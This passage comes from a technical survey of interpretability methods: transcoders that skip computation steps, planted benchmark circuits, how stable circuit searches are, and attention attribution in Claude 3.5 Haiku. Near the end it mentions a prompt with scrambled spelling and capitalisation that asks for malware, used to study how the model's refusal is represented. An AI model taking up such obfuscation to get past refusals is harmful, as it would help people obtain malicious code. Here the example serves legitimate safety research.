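i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b + d − c − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + d − c − 3)

Each term is 1 for one of the four true combinations and 0 for the other 15 inputs, so this version never computes either XOR separately.

An attribution graph based on the trained CLT would show the inputs leading straight to the answer, with no influence from the XOR results. That graph would be wrong, because the network's second layer reads only e, f, g and h. When the researchers cut the connection between the two layers, the network could no longer compute the answer.

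Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but they recovered the two steps. The second layer's transcoder read only e to h and was active only when the answer was true. It could have read a to d, which are still in the residual stream. But a PLT can't use a first-layer feature to produce the second layer's output, so it had to activate a feature in the second layer.

### Why the training penalty favours shortcuts

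The researchers argue that this was not an accident of one training run. A CLT's training loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparse activity, and neither requires the transcoder to follow the model's intermediate steps. The usual sparsity penalty also adds little to the loss when one feature writes to many layers.

In the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use, the cost of an active feature depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers. The joined vector has length

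√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √N

If N separate features each write to one layer, their decoder lengths add up to N. The penalty for writing to nine layers is therefore 3 with one feature and 9 with nine features. Some CLTs instead fix the number of active features and don't penalise decoder length, so a feature can write to extra layers without added penalty.

This discount lets a CLT merge chains of near-duplicate features. But the loss treats a repeated feature the same as a new one that a later layer computes from it. The researchers suggest two ways to tell these apart. If the later layer writes in a very different direction from the earlier one, it is probably computing something new. And if the behaviour depends on what the later layer reads from the earlier one, cutting that connection should break the behaviour.

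A shortcut can use a lookup table with many entries as long as few are active at once, because the penalty applies only to features that are active on a given input. The size of the transcoder still sets a limit, since shallow networks often need many more units than deep ones to compute the same function. To check that n pairs of inputs all differ, a two-step network like the one above needs 2n + 1 neurons, while a table needs an entry for each of the 2ⁿ true combinations. For 10 pairs, the network needs 21 neurons and the table needs 1,024 entries. For 30 pairs, the table needs over a billion entries, far more than the 30 million features in the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A real CLT is therefore more likely to skip steps in computations that depend on a few inputs than in those that combine many.

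### Whether faithfulness should mean correct predictions on new inputs

The Boolean network is tiny, and the CLT was trained on every possible input. The researchers also report signs of the same bias in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, but nobody knows the true mechanism in those models.

Critics have questioned whether a skipped step matters if the outputs are right. One said he cares about unfaithfulness only when it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the CLT on values other than 1 and −1. The one-step formula above would fail such a test. For a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the real network has e = 2 and the other three neurons at 0, so i = 2 − 1 = 1, but the one-step formula gives 0.

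The researchers welcomed the test but rejected it as a definition of faithfulness. Two programs can give the same output for every input while using different methods, as insertion sort and merge sort do.

The appropriate standard depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict a model's answers can ignore differences that never affect them, but someone who wants to know whether the model calculates or recalls its answers can't. The CLT also makes wrong predictions about interventions on the original 16 inputs. When e is 1 and the answer is true, setting e to 0 changes the network's answer, but the CLT's graph implies it would have no effect.

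### Proposed remedies for skipped steps

The researchers proposed several changes to CLT training but had not tested them systematically:

- **Add up the decoder lengths.** Summing the lengths for each layer, instead of joining the vectors first, would make writing to N layers cost N. The researchers considered this the most promising change.
- **Limit how far a feature can write.** In a model with 80 layers, a full CLT needs decoders for 3,240 pairs of layers. If each feature can write to only five layers, it needs about 400. However, a feature could still skip steps within its range.
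- **Penalise uneven activity.** Training could discourage the CLT from activating many more features in early layers than in late ones. This might force it to invent features for layers that do very little.
- **Reward agreement with the model's neurons.** The loss could favour features whose activations correlate with those of real neurons in the same layer.

One person who trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Qwen 3 using summed decoder lengths reported little change in how the active features were spread across layers. The decoder lengths also varied more, which made it harder to set the constant inside the penalty's tanh function.

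The tanh may explain why summing had so little effect. The table shows the penalty for a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, when its activation multiplied by that constant is 1.

| Method | Without tanh | With tanh |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, joined length | 2 | 0.96 |
| One feature, summed lengths | 4 | 1.00 |
| Four features, one layer each | 4 | 3.05 |

With tanh, the penalty on a strongly active feature is almost the same however many layers it writes to. Summing the lengths would matter more for weakly active features, where tanh is nearly linear.

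### Features that memorise repeated data

Per-layer transcoders recovered the right steps in the Boolean network, but they can also misrepresent a model. Olah showed this with a single layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each xᵢ is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on this data learned almost exactly these two features for each position in the list.

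Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical. The repeated input, p, has 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned a new feature of the form

y += p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

which is active on p and writes p as the output. The absolute-value layer treats p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the model had not.

For example, if λ is 1 and b is 2, the feature's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, and its output is exactly right. If the second input falls from 1 to 0.8, the activation is 2.8 − 2 = 0.8, and the feature writes 0.8 in all three positions, whereas the real layer would write 1, 0.8 and 1. The feature makes each output depend on all three inputs, although the model computes each one from its own input.

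Memorising features form only if an input is repeated in the transcoder's training data and the training includes a sparsity penalty, which penalises active features. The penalty favours memorisation because a memorising transcoder needs only one active feature to reproduce p, while an accurate one needs three. When Olah varied the repetition rate and the strength of the penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on their product. Large models probably do memorise some inputs, so a memorising feature in a real transcoder is a mistake only if the model has no matching mechanism.

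### Jacobian matching

The memorising feature gives the right output on p but the wrong response to small changes. Olah therefore added a term to the training loss that compares the Jacobians, or matrices of derivatives, of the layer and the transcoder:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

which adds up the squared differences between the two matrices. For the first three positions of p, the real Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising feature with λ = 1 has nine 1s. Six entries are wrong, so the penalty is 6 even though the output is perfect.

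Calculating full Jacobians for a large model would take a lot of compute. Olah instead multiplied both matrices by random vectors and compared the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor. Adding the penalty removed the memorising feature, although the features for the first three positions remained slightly distorted.

For layers with ReLU neurons, the Jacobian is a sum of the connections through the neurons active on a given input, so matching it constrains how the transcoder computes its output. A similar comparison should show that the CLT computes its output differently from the Boolean network. When the answer is true, raising e raises i by the same amount in the real network, but no active second-layer feature in the CLT reads e.

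Jacobian matching has limits. A transcoder could match the slopes with features that have large weights but are barely active, which keeps an ordinary sparsity penalty low. The tanh penalty reduces this advantage. Superposition is also a problem. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the model's Jacobian contains small effects from them that the transcoder shouldn't copy. Olah therefore doesn't recommend an exact match, and he described the results as very preliminary.

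### Planting circuits in transformers

To test methods that search for circuits of heads and MLPs, researchers need many transformers with known mechanisms. Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a language for operations on sequences, into transformer weights. Miller and colleagues' model that calculates the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x is based on one of these programs. However, compiled models are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition.

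Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained new transformers to carry out the same programs with more ordinary weights. Of their 86 models, 85 come from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. To plant a circuit, they assigned each step of the program to a head or MLP in the new transformer. During training, they replaced a step's value with its value on another input, made the same swap in the matching component, and trained the transformer to give the same answer as the altered program.

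Components without an assigned step could still affect the answer, so Gupta and colleagues also replaced the values of those components and penalised any change in the output. In the resulting models, components inside the circuit had large effects and those outside had almost none.

The circuit is still not known perfectly. Replacing a component's values with their averages changed the output only for components in the circuit, but replacing them with zeros also changed it for components outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider ablation with zeros unreliable.

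The training also has more direct control over which components matter than over which connections they use. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that keeping only the listed connections can leave out information the circuit needs, so they kept every outgoing connection of the circuit's components. A search method that returns an unlisted connection has therefore not necessarily made a mistake.

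### How well search methods recover planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, with the gradient-based methods EAP and EAP-IG. They also tested subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which nodes or edges to keep. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one.

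ACDC did significantly better than every method except EAP-IG. Its advantage over node-based probing was clear (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier tests on a few tasks had found little difference between the two. Plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained each model until it made no errors on the validation data. EAP's result may therefore be partly an artefact of how they planted the circuits.

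Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, found that InterpBench contains less variety than its size suggests. They excluded one defective model and 48 others whose circuits duplicated those of eight models they kept, then repeated the comparison on 15 InterpBench models and one new model.

The table gives median values for the first three measures and the mean for CMD. Precision is the share of selected edges that are true, and recall is the share of true edges that the method found, for circuits no larger than the planted one. CMD, the MIB benchmark's distance measure, is lower when circuits match the model's behaviour more closely.

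| Method | Precision | Recall | AUROC | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.979 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.975 | 0.05 |
| EAP | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.960 | 0.17 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.855 | 0.05 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.848 | 0.14 |

Even the best methods missed about 40% of the true edges at this size, although their AUROC scores were close to 1. This can happen because the planted circuits typically contain only about 6% of the model's edges. Suppose a model has 262 edges, of which 15 are true, and a method ranks 15 false edges above all the true ones and the other 232 below them. The AUROC is 232 / 247 ≈ 0.94, but a circuit made of the top 15 edges contains no true ones.

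Edge-based probing had a much better (lower) CMD than EAP but recovered fewer of the true edges. A circuit can therefore match the model's behaviour without finding its mechanism, as the small pruned circuits in weight-sparse models also suggested. For probing, choosing edges gave higher recall and a much lower CMD than choosing nodes, but the same precision.

The ranking also depends on how AUROC is calculated. The scores in the table use every possible threshold where the method allows it. When Tan and colleagues used only ten fixed circuit sizes, as MIB does, EAP-IG, rather than ACDC, had the highest median.

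They also trained a neural network on some of the planted circuits and used it to score edges in new models. Its recall was 0.46 when it could pass information between connected edges and 0.30 when it scored each edge separately. This supports judging edges in context, although ACDC and both gradient methods still recovered more true edges than the network did.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, counted the edges that would have to be added or removed to correct each circuit. Across 17 InterpBench tasks, the average was 3.0 for EAP-IG and 3.6 for EAP. Real connections missing from the circuit made up 75% of EAP-IG's errors and 72% of EAP's, and the rest were false connections included in it. These shares depend partly on the threshold, since a looser one would admit more of both real and false edges.

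### Faithfulness scores that prefer the wrong circuit

Researchers can also use planted circuits to test the faithfulness scores themselves. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They replaced everything outside each circuit with values from other prompts, and called a circuit better if its answers on new prompts matched the full model's more often. They then checked whether a faithfulness score based on KL divergence, calculated on separate prompts, ranked the better circuit higher.

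Faithfulness scores calculated with zeros could be badly wrong. In one InterpBench task, an altered circuit scored higher than the planted one in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, the altered circuit's answers matched the model's 61 percentage points less often on average. With values from other prompts, the altered circuit scored higher in only 1% of comparisons, and the difference in answers was less than a tenth of a percentage point.

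The score also misranked circuits that search methods had found. With values from other prompts, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 2.5% of InterpBench pairs for EAP-IG and 16.2% for edge-based probing. Following the score in these cases lost at most 0.34 percentage points on average, so most of the mistakes were between almost equally good circuits.

Geng and colleagues suspect that the cause is the replacement values, which change the conditions in which the circuit's components work. They selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, and the same restorations worked on prompts not used in the search. But they tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, and some rankings may have been easy to reverse. The replacement values are also a less obvious explanation when both measures use the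 same kind of replacement. In that case, part of the disagreement arises because one measure compares whole probability distributions and the other compares only the chosen answers.

### How closely planted circuits resemble learned ones

Gupta and colleagues checked whether their models behave like ordinary ones. In one example they plotted, the weights had nearly the same distribution as those of a transformer trained in the usual way on the same task, while the Tracr model's weights did not. They also ablated the components that ACDC rejected and measured how accuracy changed at different thresholds. The changes in their models correlated more strongly with those in ordinary models than the changes in Tracr models did.

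These checks compare small models with other small models that do the same single task, whereas a language model does many tasks at once with the same components. Gupta and colleagues see InterpBench as a minimum standard, since a method that can't find circuits in such simple models is unlikely to find them in large ones. EAP may be an exception, because unusually small gradients may be the only reason it failed on their models.

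Planting also works only for some programs. Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 circuits to the collection, but 21 of the trained transformers didn't reproduce the original program's behaviour on new inputs. The circuits available for testing are therefore skewed towards programs that a small transformer can learn to follow in the prescribed way.

Learned circuits appear harder to recover than planted ones. In Geng and colleagues' tests, planted circuits gave the same answers as the full model on 97% to 100% of new prompts. The published circuit for completing Python documentation, from a model trained in the ordinary way, did so on only 34%. The worse of two discovered circuits also received the better faithfulness score about twice as often in the ordinary models (18.0% compared with 8.7%), although the tasks and models differed in other ways.

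Yin and colleagues found that a method without interventions did about as well as EAP-IG on InterpBench. The method uses regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components, and its circuits were wrong by an average of 3.2 edges. This suggests that in models with a single task, correlation is often a good guide to which components affect each other. But in GPT-2 small, regression linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words such as "himself", a connection Yin and colleagues considered spurious. Bayat Makou and colleagues also note concerns that results from synthetic models may not transfer to naturally trained ones.

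*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* builds its benchmark for AI agents on InterpBench, using 84 circuits with 163 components whose roles are known from the original programs.

None of these comparisons covers attribution graphs based on transcoders. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders because their models have too few features for a meaningful test, which is also a problem for transcoders. The clearest evidence about how transcoders misrepresent a known mechanism therefore comes from much smaller networks, such as the Boolean and absolute-value models.

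## Evidence from repeating the search

Nobody knows the true mechanism in an ordinary language model, but researchers can still check whether a search method gives consistent results. If a circuit is the only mechanism behind a behaviour, running the same method on new examples of the same task should return much the same circuit. Ablation tests don't check this, because they test one circuit at a time and a different circuit might pass just as well.

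The usual measure of similarity between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have an index of 50 / 150 = 0.33.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt ran ACDC, which prunes edges one at a time, on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model then has to produce the sixth word. The words' meaning doesn't matter, so the researchers could replace them without changing the task.

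They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training text, and added a control condition that samples words from all four bands according to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using freshly sampled prompts each time. This produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours.

In the four larger models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, and removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%. But the circuits' edges varied a lot, especially in the larger models.

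| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs for the same condition. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. ACDC also kept more edges for rare words in the four larger models. A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

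### What the differing edges do

To test that conclusion, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the strict core, the edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions. They then added the edges it had selected for only one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.76 on that band and by 0.73 on the other conditions, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 0.01. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. Circuits also had 99% to 102% of their original accuracy on prompts from another run of the same condition.

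The edges still had a small advantage on their own band, between 0.016 and 0.029. The researchers attribute it to the ablation method, since it was no longer statistically significant when they replaced values with averages. But in the three largest models, the advantage was larger with averages (about 0.05 to 0.07) and was non-significant only because the results were noisier. A small amount of real specialisation is therefore still possible.

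They also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But this figure comes from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the stream may already contain the answer, so it is weak evidence about the earlier steps.

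To test whether the method can detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two known ones. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of the models. In those six, circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

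Results for subject–verb agreement, a second task, were similar to those for copying. Edges found for one band gave 94% to 99% as much benefit on the other bands, but the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger.

### Why pruning makes arbitrary choices

When two components write the same information to the residual stream, ACDC drops one and keeps the other, and small differences in the prompts can change which one it keeps. For Pythia-1.4B, ACDC removed an edge if doing so raised the KL divergence by less than 0.00063. Suppose edges P and Q are interchangeable. If removing P raises the divergence by 0.0006 on one set of prompts, ACDC drops P and then has to keep Q. If removing P raises it by 0.0007 on another set, ACDC keeps P and can drop Q instead.

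Suppose a circuit needs one edge from each of 100 such pairs, and each run picks that edge at random. Two runs will agree on about 50 pairs, so their Jaccard index will be about 0.33 even though both circuits work equally well. The index of 0.385 for Pythia-1.4B is not much higher.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found signs that the edges specific to one band were borderline cases of this kind. They ranked all edges by EAP-IG, which estimates importance from gradients. Between 59% and 84% of the band-specific edges ranked too low to be in an EAP-IG circuit of the same size, while edges in the strict core typically ranked well above the cutoff.

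Random choices between the two edges of each pair would also explain why the strict core, the edges common to all five circuits, performs badly. Five runs would all select the same edge from a pair only once in 16 times, so the core would contain neither edge from most pairs. But one edge from each pair would always appear in at least three of the five circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core had only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. In the four larger models, adding the edges shared by three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit.

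This majority core would work even if every choice were a coin toss, so its success doesn't prove that the model has a stable core. Better evidence is that 57% to 82% of the strict core's edges recurred in all three runs, compared with about 1% of band-specific edges. The strict core also includes much of the known copying mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, it contains all 25 heads that attend to the answer in the way expected of induction heads.

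### Keeping connections or whole components

These results depend on edge-level evaluation, which leaves only the circuit's chosen connections intact. Many studies instead use source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one chosen connection. If a circuit contains only one of the 409 outgoing connections of a first-layer head in GPT-2 small, edge-level evaluation corrupts the other 408, while source-level evaluation leaves them intact.

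Evaluating the strict core at source level instead of edge level raised its accuracy by 0.22 in Pythia-70M and by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B (from about 0.12 to about 0.97). The complete circuit scored only 0.88 at edge level, so much of the strict core's source-level accuracy must have come from connections that ACDC had not selected.

Methods that score components instead of connections, such as direct logit attribution, can select a head but not the connections through which it acts. If researchers keep the top-scoring heads with all their outgoing connections and the model still works, they learn that those heads are sufficient together, but not how information moves between them, because two different wirings of the same heads would give the same result.

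Lists of components also tend to look more repeatable than lists of edges. On average, the edges common to all five conditions made up 27% to 74% of a circuit's edges, depending on the model, but involved 48% to 91% of its components. A list of components specifies less than a list of edges, so its greater stability is not evidence that it is a more faithful explanation.

Edge-level evaluation is the right test for claims about connections but can be too strict for claims about components, so Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection when they tested planted circuits.

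### How much EAP-IG circuits vary

Gradient methods avoid ACDC's sequence of removals, but their circuits vary too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. They drew each version from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. The error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

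| Model | Task | Jaccard index | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Later year | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Indirect object | 0.39 | 0.66 |

The Llama circuits with errors of 0.66 and 0.80 mostly failed to reproduce the model's behavior, so their instability doesn't show that the model has many good circuits. When the researchers generated new indirect-object datasets instead of resampling one, the Llama circuits' Jaccard index rose to 0.86 and their error fell to 0.15. The later-year result is more troubling because those circuits usually gave the model's answer but shared less than half of their combined edges.

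Part of the variation was present even when effects were measured exactly. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge exactly in GPT-2 small and found that an edge's effect often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. For EAP, the simpler gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the standard error to about 5% of the mean. That is precise enough to identify a strong edge but not to choose between two edges close to the cut-off.

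Changing the settings also changed the circuits. In an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model, two variants of EAP-IG gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the later-year task, with errors of 0.20 and 0.19. The two circuits shared only 3 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086. For the same task in GPT-2 small, the researchers produced 330 circuits by varying several settings at once. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit and 44 in at least half. The most common edge appeared in 91.5% of the circuits.

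### Families of circuits for single prompts

Some of the variation between prompts is systematic. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco and colleagues describe families of single-prompt circuits that follow the format of the indirect-object prompt. One important difference in format is whether the name the model should predict comes first, as in "Mary and John went to the store", or second, as in "John and Mary went to the store".

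In GPT-2 small, one of the heads that copy the right name to the output appears in the circuits for both orders but relies on different incoming signals in each. A direct score could credit this head equally in both cases and miss the difference. A single circuit averaged over both orders could also miss it, and the selected edges might change with the proportion of each order in the sample because the model handles the two orders differently.

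It is less clear how much the differences matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family also works on prompts from another. In the copying task, that test showed that circuits with different edges were largely interchangeable.

### Counting every explanation in a small network

In a very small network, researchers can list all the circuits instead of sampling them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that made no errors.

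They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate whose value matched the neuron's activity. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid readings, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from two proposed algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's steps should. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

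The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four functions.

These counts may exaggerate the problem for language models. Some of the circuits probably differ only in parts that have no effect on the result, and a circuit that computes XOR by itself may not be the one the intact network uses. Requiring an explanation to account for the excluded neurons would rule out some candidates. Choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, since Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation.

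### Noisy search or no unique circuit

These results may mean that the search is noisy and that combining several runs will recover a stable circuit. The recurring edges in the strict core support this interpretation, as does the copying study, where combining the three runs for each condition raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Only the subject–verb circuits in GPT-2 small meet that standard in the table above.

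The other interpretation is that a task may have no unique circuit. More data reduces noise, but it doesn't help us choose between explanations that satisfy the same criteria equally well. The exhaustive search in small networks demonstrates this problem directly. In the Pythia models, the evidence supports both interpretations, that the searches are noisy and that several subgraphs are interchangeable. It doesn't show whether the intact model runs several independent pathways at once. Testing that would require ablating several circuits together.

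Faithfulness scores are unreliable for choosing between candidate circuits. In Geng and colleagues' tests on ordinary language models, the worse of two equal-sized circuits got the better score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method.

Voting can also hide backups. If P and Q are interchangeable, a vote may keep P and discard Q. The resulting circuit is compact and works, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about both. For that purpose, how often each edge appears across runs is more useful than a single voted circuit, because edges that replace each other in different runs may be backups.

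### Single-layer scores and feature graphs

Direct logit attribution involves no search or training, so repeating it on the same prompt returns the same scores. The scores can still vary between prompts, and repeatability alone doesn't make them faithful.

Attribution graphs for a single prompt avoid the problem of averaging over prompts, but they depend on a trained transcoder. Training starts from random weights, so two transcoders with similar reconstruction errors might learn different features and produce different graphs. The Jaccard index can't compare these graphs directly, because a feature in one transcoder has no labelled counterpart in the other. A researcher would have to match the features first, or instead check whether the two graphs predict the same results when someone intervenes on the model.

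Bayat Makou and colleagues consider it an open question whether feature circuits are as non-unique as circuits of heads and MLPs. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders gave different explanations of the Boolean network, which is one reason to expect some disagreement.

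## Evidence from case studies on real models

Researchers can also check a single attribution graph against an intervention, an earlier analysis or a second graph of the same prompt. One prompt is enough to prove that a method can fail in a particular way, but not to show how often it fails, because researchers choose their prompts. For example, Ameisen and colleagues mostly studied prompts where the interesting part of the computation lay outside the attention patterns, and they picked their counterexamples to illustrate known weaknesses.

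### Prompts on which attention decides the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, edges run from features for the first "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" as the next word, and directly to the "Sally" logit. The graph shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word rather than another.

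The missing step is induction, which a graph with frozen attention can't include. The heads attend to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt" earlier. Researchers noticed the gap easily because they already understood induction from small models without MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues concede that older methods could explain such a prompt, so their graph is arguably worse than those methods here.

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The attribution graph traced the answer "B" mainly to a feature that activates on tokens following "(b)". This explains how the letter reached the output, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

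On further investigation, the researchers found three features that are active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. Their account of how the features led to "B" was largely conjecture. They report that frozen attention made the graphs "essentially useless" on many other prompts, but they don't estimate the share of prompts affected.

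### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to explain where heads attend. Before the softmax, a head's attention score for two positions is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the receiving position, x_k is the stream at the source position, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each stream as a sum of features plus a bias and an error. Let aᵢ and vᵢ be the activation and direction of feature i at the receiving position, and bⱼ and wⱼ those of feature j at the source. Multiplying out gives

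score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK wⱼ) + terms for the biases and errors

Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features. If the two activations are 2 and 3 and the bracketed product is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. With 100 active features at each position, the sum has 10,000 terms, so the researchers list the largest first.

These terms explain the score but not the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of other positions. A score of 5 gives a weight of 0.95 if the only other position scores 2, but 0.5 if it also scores 5. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, but they still have to look by hand for the terms that kept a head from attending elsewhere.

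Researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge. This is hard to calculate for an ordinary attribution graph, because the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. No edge can then pass through a chain of heads, so each head's share is easy to calculate.

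However, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so these edges may be accurate only for inputs very close to one prompt. The researchers tried two other designs, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions. Their graphs explain attention better than the original ones but lack the exact edges between features that transcoders provide.

### What the attention scores revealed

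On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovered two steps. At the first "Sally", a group of heads matched features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and copied the information that "Sally" was an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular.

This resembles the usual account of induction but is more specific, because the heads matched names with titles instead of matching each token with the one before it. Word position may also contribute, but Kamath and colleagues did not study its effect.

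To test the explanation, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only from the attention calculation in heads that carried the edge. Haiku then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze attention in the remaining heads. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate for the change, which is known as self-repair.

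In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads tended to attend to correct answers, especially when the context involved choosing between options. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer. The new graph still didn't show how Haiku had worked out that 1945 was correct, because error nodes hid the information coming from the question.

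Another case shows why adding up heads can be misleading. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers traced back to similar features at the word "banana", so the source features didn't explain the difference, but the heads did. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another group did when it clashed.

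Kamath and colleagues then strengthened a feature for red and weakened one for yellow in the queries of these heads, which was enough to change the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence for the mechanism they had expected, in which the model first recalls the banana's colour and then compares it with the colour in the question. The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23.

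All these examples come from one company's model. Outside researchers can use the OpenMOSS graphs on Neuronpedia to look for similar mechanisms in Qwen3-1.7B, an open model.

### A refusal that begins at error nodes

A graph doesn't show the effects of freezing attention, but it does show reconstruction errors, as error nodes. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalisation asks Haiku to write malware, and Haiku refuses. The graph contains refusal features at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. Tracing stops at these nodes, so the graph doesn't show how the model recognised the request.

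The transcoder probably reconstructs this prompt poorly because it is so unlike ordinary text, but the problem also occurs with less unusual prompts. In a joint post by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that error nodes often prevent them from tracing the circuits they care about.

Direct logit attribution has no error nodes, but it could identify only the late components that directly produced the refusal. On a prompt like this one, the attribution graph has little advantage over direct logit attribution.

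### Features that stay off

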